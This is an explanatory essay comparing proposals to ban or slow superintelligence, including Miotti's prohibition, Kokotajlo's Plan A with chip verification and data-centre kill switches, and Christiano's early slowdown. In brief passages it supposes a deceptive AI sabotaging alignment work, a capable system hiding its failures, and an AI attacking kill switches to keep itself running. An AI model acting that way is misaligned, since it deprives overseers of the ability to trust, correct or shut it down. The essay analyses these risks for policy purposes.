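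Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement in which each member makes sure nobody is building it on its territory. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build it. He urges governments to act soon, without waiting for another warning shot, because within a few years better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make a dangerous project too small to find. Like Miotti, Wildavsky and Weiner thought, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, that a society would have to anticipate this kind of danger rather than rely on trial and error.

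Miotti's main precedent is nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. A ban on superintelligence, however, would require every country to refrain from building something, and nuclear diplomacy has done less well at that, since nine countries now have the bomb. A superintelligence ban would be easier to negotiate in that no country would have to give up something it already has. But the data centres and research that could lead to superintelligence also produce very profitable goods, which would make a ban harder to negotiate than one on reactors for making plutonium, which have few other uses.

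Miotti has some political support. In 2025 Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. More than 150 British and Canadian legislators have called for binding limits on it, up to a ban.

### A slowdown until 2040

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence without banning it. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is called Plan A because it is a recommendation. The group does not predict that it will happen, and puts the chance of something like it at 5–20%.

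The plan has four principles. The first is to buy time by prohibiting rapid leaps driven by automated AI research, so that progress stays close to its historical yearly pace. The second is to make research public. Labs would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but customer conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a finished model) so that outsiders could check their work (Axios' *First look*).

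The third principle is to let other companies and countries catch up, so that nobody has an overwhelming lead. The fourth is to make progress reversible. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, they could race much faster than before. If computing power doubled every year, they would have 32 times as much after five years. The plan would therefore have new data centres destroyed if the deal failed. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's data centres, or build its own in a third country, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The scenario suggests Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones.

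By the mid-2030s the countries would pause at AI that outperforms top human experts and use that AI to work on alignment. At first, separately trained AI systems would monitor one another while teams of people tried to break the safeguards. Researchers would then try to make the expert-level systems honest and cooperative, even if not yet provably safe, and deploy many of them to develop a more reliable solution. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of work by human researchers alone probably wouldn't be enough, so the plan depends on people first aligning the systems that would do most of the research. A deceptive system could sabotage the solution while appearing to work on it.

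Like Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo doubts that labs can just fix problems as they find them, because a capable system may hide the failures that matter most. He adds that a lab racing at full speed doesn't have time for expensive safety work.

He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, compared with the 80% or 90% he has given for a race. If his estimates are right, the plan would greatly reduce the risk and still leave far more than engineers would accept in an aeroplane. But the chance that governments adopt it and then avoid catastrophe would be only about 4–17%.

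### How inspectors could check a deal

Inspectors could start by counting chips. Few companies design and manufacture the most advanced ones, so governments could use production and sales records to estimate how many each country has. Each country would then declare its large data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would check the declared totals against the estimates. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare. Satellite images and electricity use could reveal large sites that a country had left out.

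Finding the chips doesn't show whether they are training models or serving customers, so a deal that limits only training requires some way to tell the two apart. Inspectors would need devices that monitor how chips are working, equipment that restricts a data centre to running finished models, and audits that protect customers' privacy. Kokotajlo says engineers still have to build these and test them against people trying to cheat. He estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

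| Check | What it could show | What a cheater could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from factory to buyer | How many advanced chips each country should have | Smuggled chips, chips bought before counting began, less advanced chips |
| Declaring data centres, with satellite and power monitoring | Large sites and whether their chips match the count | Many small sites |
| Inspections and monitoring devices | Whether a site is training models or serving customers | Research disguised as customer use |
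| Published research | Dangerous methods at declared labs | A new method that a lab keeps to itself |

The missing 1% could still provide a lot of computing power. Suppose, hypothetically, that the world has 20 million advanced chips, each doing 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about a third of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. If a country hid 1% of them and linked them together, those 200,000 chips could do 10^25 operations in about two days. Even 2,000 chips could do it in a little over six months. Cheating on that scale would break the pause in the Sanders bill, though the largest training runs now use far more than 10^25 operations.

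Kokotajlo replies that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the public ones. That is a good argument for a slowdown, in which the public projects keep improving and the cheater falls further behind, but a weaker one for a complete prohibition like ControlAI's. If everybody else has stopped, even a slow cheater could succeed given enough time, so inspectors would have to find smaller projects under a ban than under a slowdown. Public research also helps cheaters, who could copy published methods and save their hidden chips for the last steps.

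### Christiano's case for slowing first

Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI could become far more capable within six to twelve months. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, governance and risk management needed to slow down later, when it will matter most. His last lecture covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

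The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the means to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down in the meantime. Christiano argues that the slowdown has to start before the institution is ready, because an institution takes years to create and AI may outpace it much sooner.

The early slowdown can be milder than the later one, so it doesn't require a government that can already force every lab to stop. OpenAI voluntarily delayed some training in August 2026, without an inspector or a treaty, while stopping a lab completely against its will would require both legal authority and a way to check compliance. The usual argument for waiting is that a month's delay is worth more later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Waiting makes sense only if people will be able to stop at that point, and Christiano doubts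 that they will.

| Proposal | What it would do if it worked | What does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Keep American labs from building superintelligence or keeping models with a listed trait, even internally | The law, the department and its staff, and tests that a model can't fool |
| ControlAI's prohibition | Keep every country from building it, with sanctions on outsiders who try | The agreement, its inspectors and a shared definition |
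| Plan A | Delay it by about a decade and use the time to solve alignment | The US–China deal, the monitoring devices, the kill switches and aligned expert-level AI |
| Christiano's early slowdown | Keep AI from advancing faster than people's ability to stop it | Shared standards, authority to order a halt, and an agreed sign that the brakes work |

All four proposals aim mainly to prevent a loss of control. Plan A's kill switches could also help stop one already under way, because a foreign government could shut down a data centre whose own operators had lost control of it. The switches would work only on systems that had stayed in those data centres, and an AI system acting to keep itself running would have reason to attack the switches. A government might also use them in an unrelated dispute.

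### Where governments stand

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on 23 November 2026 for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is a short time for diplomats to agree on a framework, though it is long by Christiano's estimates. The Secretary-General can't compel any country to take part.

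Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts could help. RubyGems, for example, went months without knowing whose agents had flooded it. But the signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, according to TNW. A slowdown would need those two countries more than anyone else.

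China's warnings have become stronger. According to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Such warnings may partly concern the Party's political control, and neither statement included an offer to accept foreign inspectors.

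Trump told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described AI as a race that the United States was winning. He met Xi Jinping in Washington the week Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party, asked the two presidents to agree on basic inspections. The US and Chinese governments had endorsed principles at the G20 in early September that advise against creating new regulators just for AI, according to Forkast. The bill and the UN proposal both depend on creating such bodies.

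### Whether rivals would keep a deal

Opponents of a slowdown often say that if American labs stop, China will build superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about the risk and that giving up on diplomacy early is a mistake. The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence of that concern, but a government can fear a technology and still want to control it before its rivals do.

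Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes a more serious objection. He accepts that the United States and China could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but says this doesn't settle who would keep the lead, who would set the limits or who would inspect sites with military links. Plan A appeals to Beijing because it gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington is likely to reject it for the same reasons. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspectors' ability to catch violations would not make either government want to sign.

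Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing one slows the other. If so, the United States could start without an agreement with China and lose less of its lead than opponents of a slowdown fear, though it would still lose some. Casar says some people in the tech industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Nobody can be sure how far Chinese labs would advance on their own.

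### Who would hold the power

A ban also gives power to whoever enforces it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who doubts that superintelligence is coming, thinks the danger comes from the people who control AI. Under the Sanders bill, officials could decide which companies may build advanced AI and order them to change or destroy a system. The president would nominate the head of the new department, and the current president says he wants to encourage superintelligence. An administration could use the same powers to stop a dangerous model or to favour a friendly company.

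Kokotajlo's group proposed spreading power by letting many companies in several countries reach the frontier, with each country regulating its own industry and everyone able to see the results. The arrangement would begin with the United States and China, and later include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Having more companies at the frontier also creates more places where somebody could cheat or lose control of a system. A country with neither chips nor a large AI programme would still depend on decisions made elsewhere.

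### The cost of delay

Supporters of rapid development expect superintelligence to cure diseases, produce cheap energy and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. Kokotajlo's proposed slowdown would still change people's lives quickly, and he told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers". In Plan A, the economy still roughly doubles every year at peak growth, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, while the rest live on a dividend from AI. He thinks that even if AI were frozen at today's abilities, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

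About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, delaying it by a year would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if the delay cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting people not yet born would favour delay even more strongly. But the calculation supports delay only if the extra time makes AI safer, which it might not if careful labs stopped and careless ones caught up.

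A permanent ban has a bigger downside than a delay because it would forbid superintelligence even after researchers had learned to control it. Congress could repeal the ban, but legislators might not trust the researchers' evidence. OpenAI has described raising the limits on AI gradually as safety methods improve. This avoids the need for a repeal, but someone would still have to decide when the methods are good enough.

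A long delay could also become harder to enforce. Miotti expects better algorithms and chips to make dangerous projects hard to find within a few years, while Plan A would have to keep working until 2040. If he is right, governments would also have to restrict research into building powerful AI with less computing, but Plan A would have labs publish that research.
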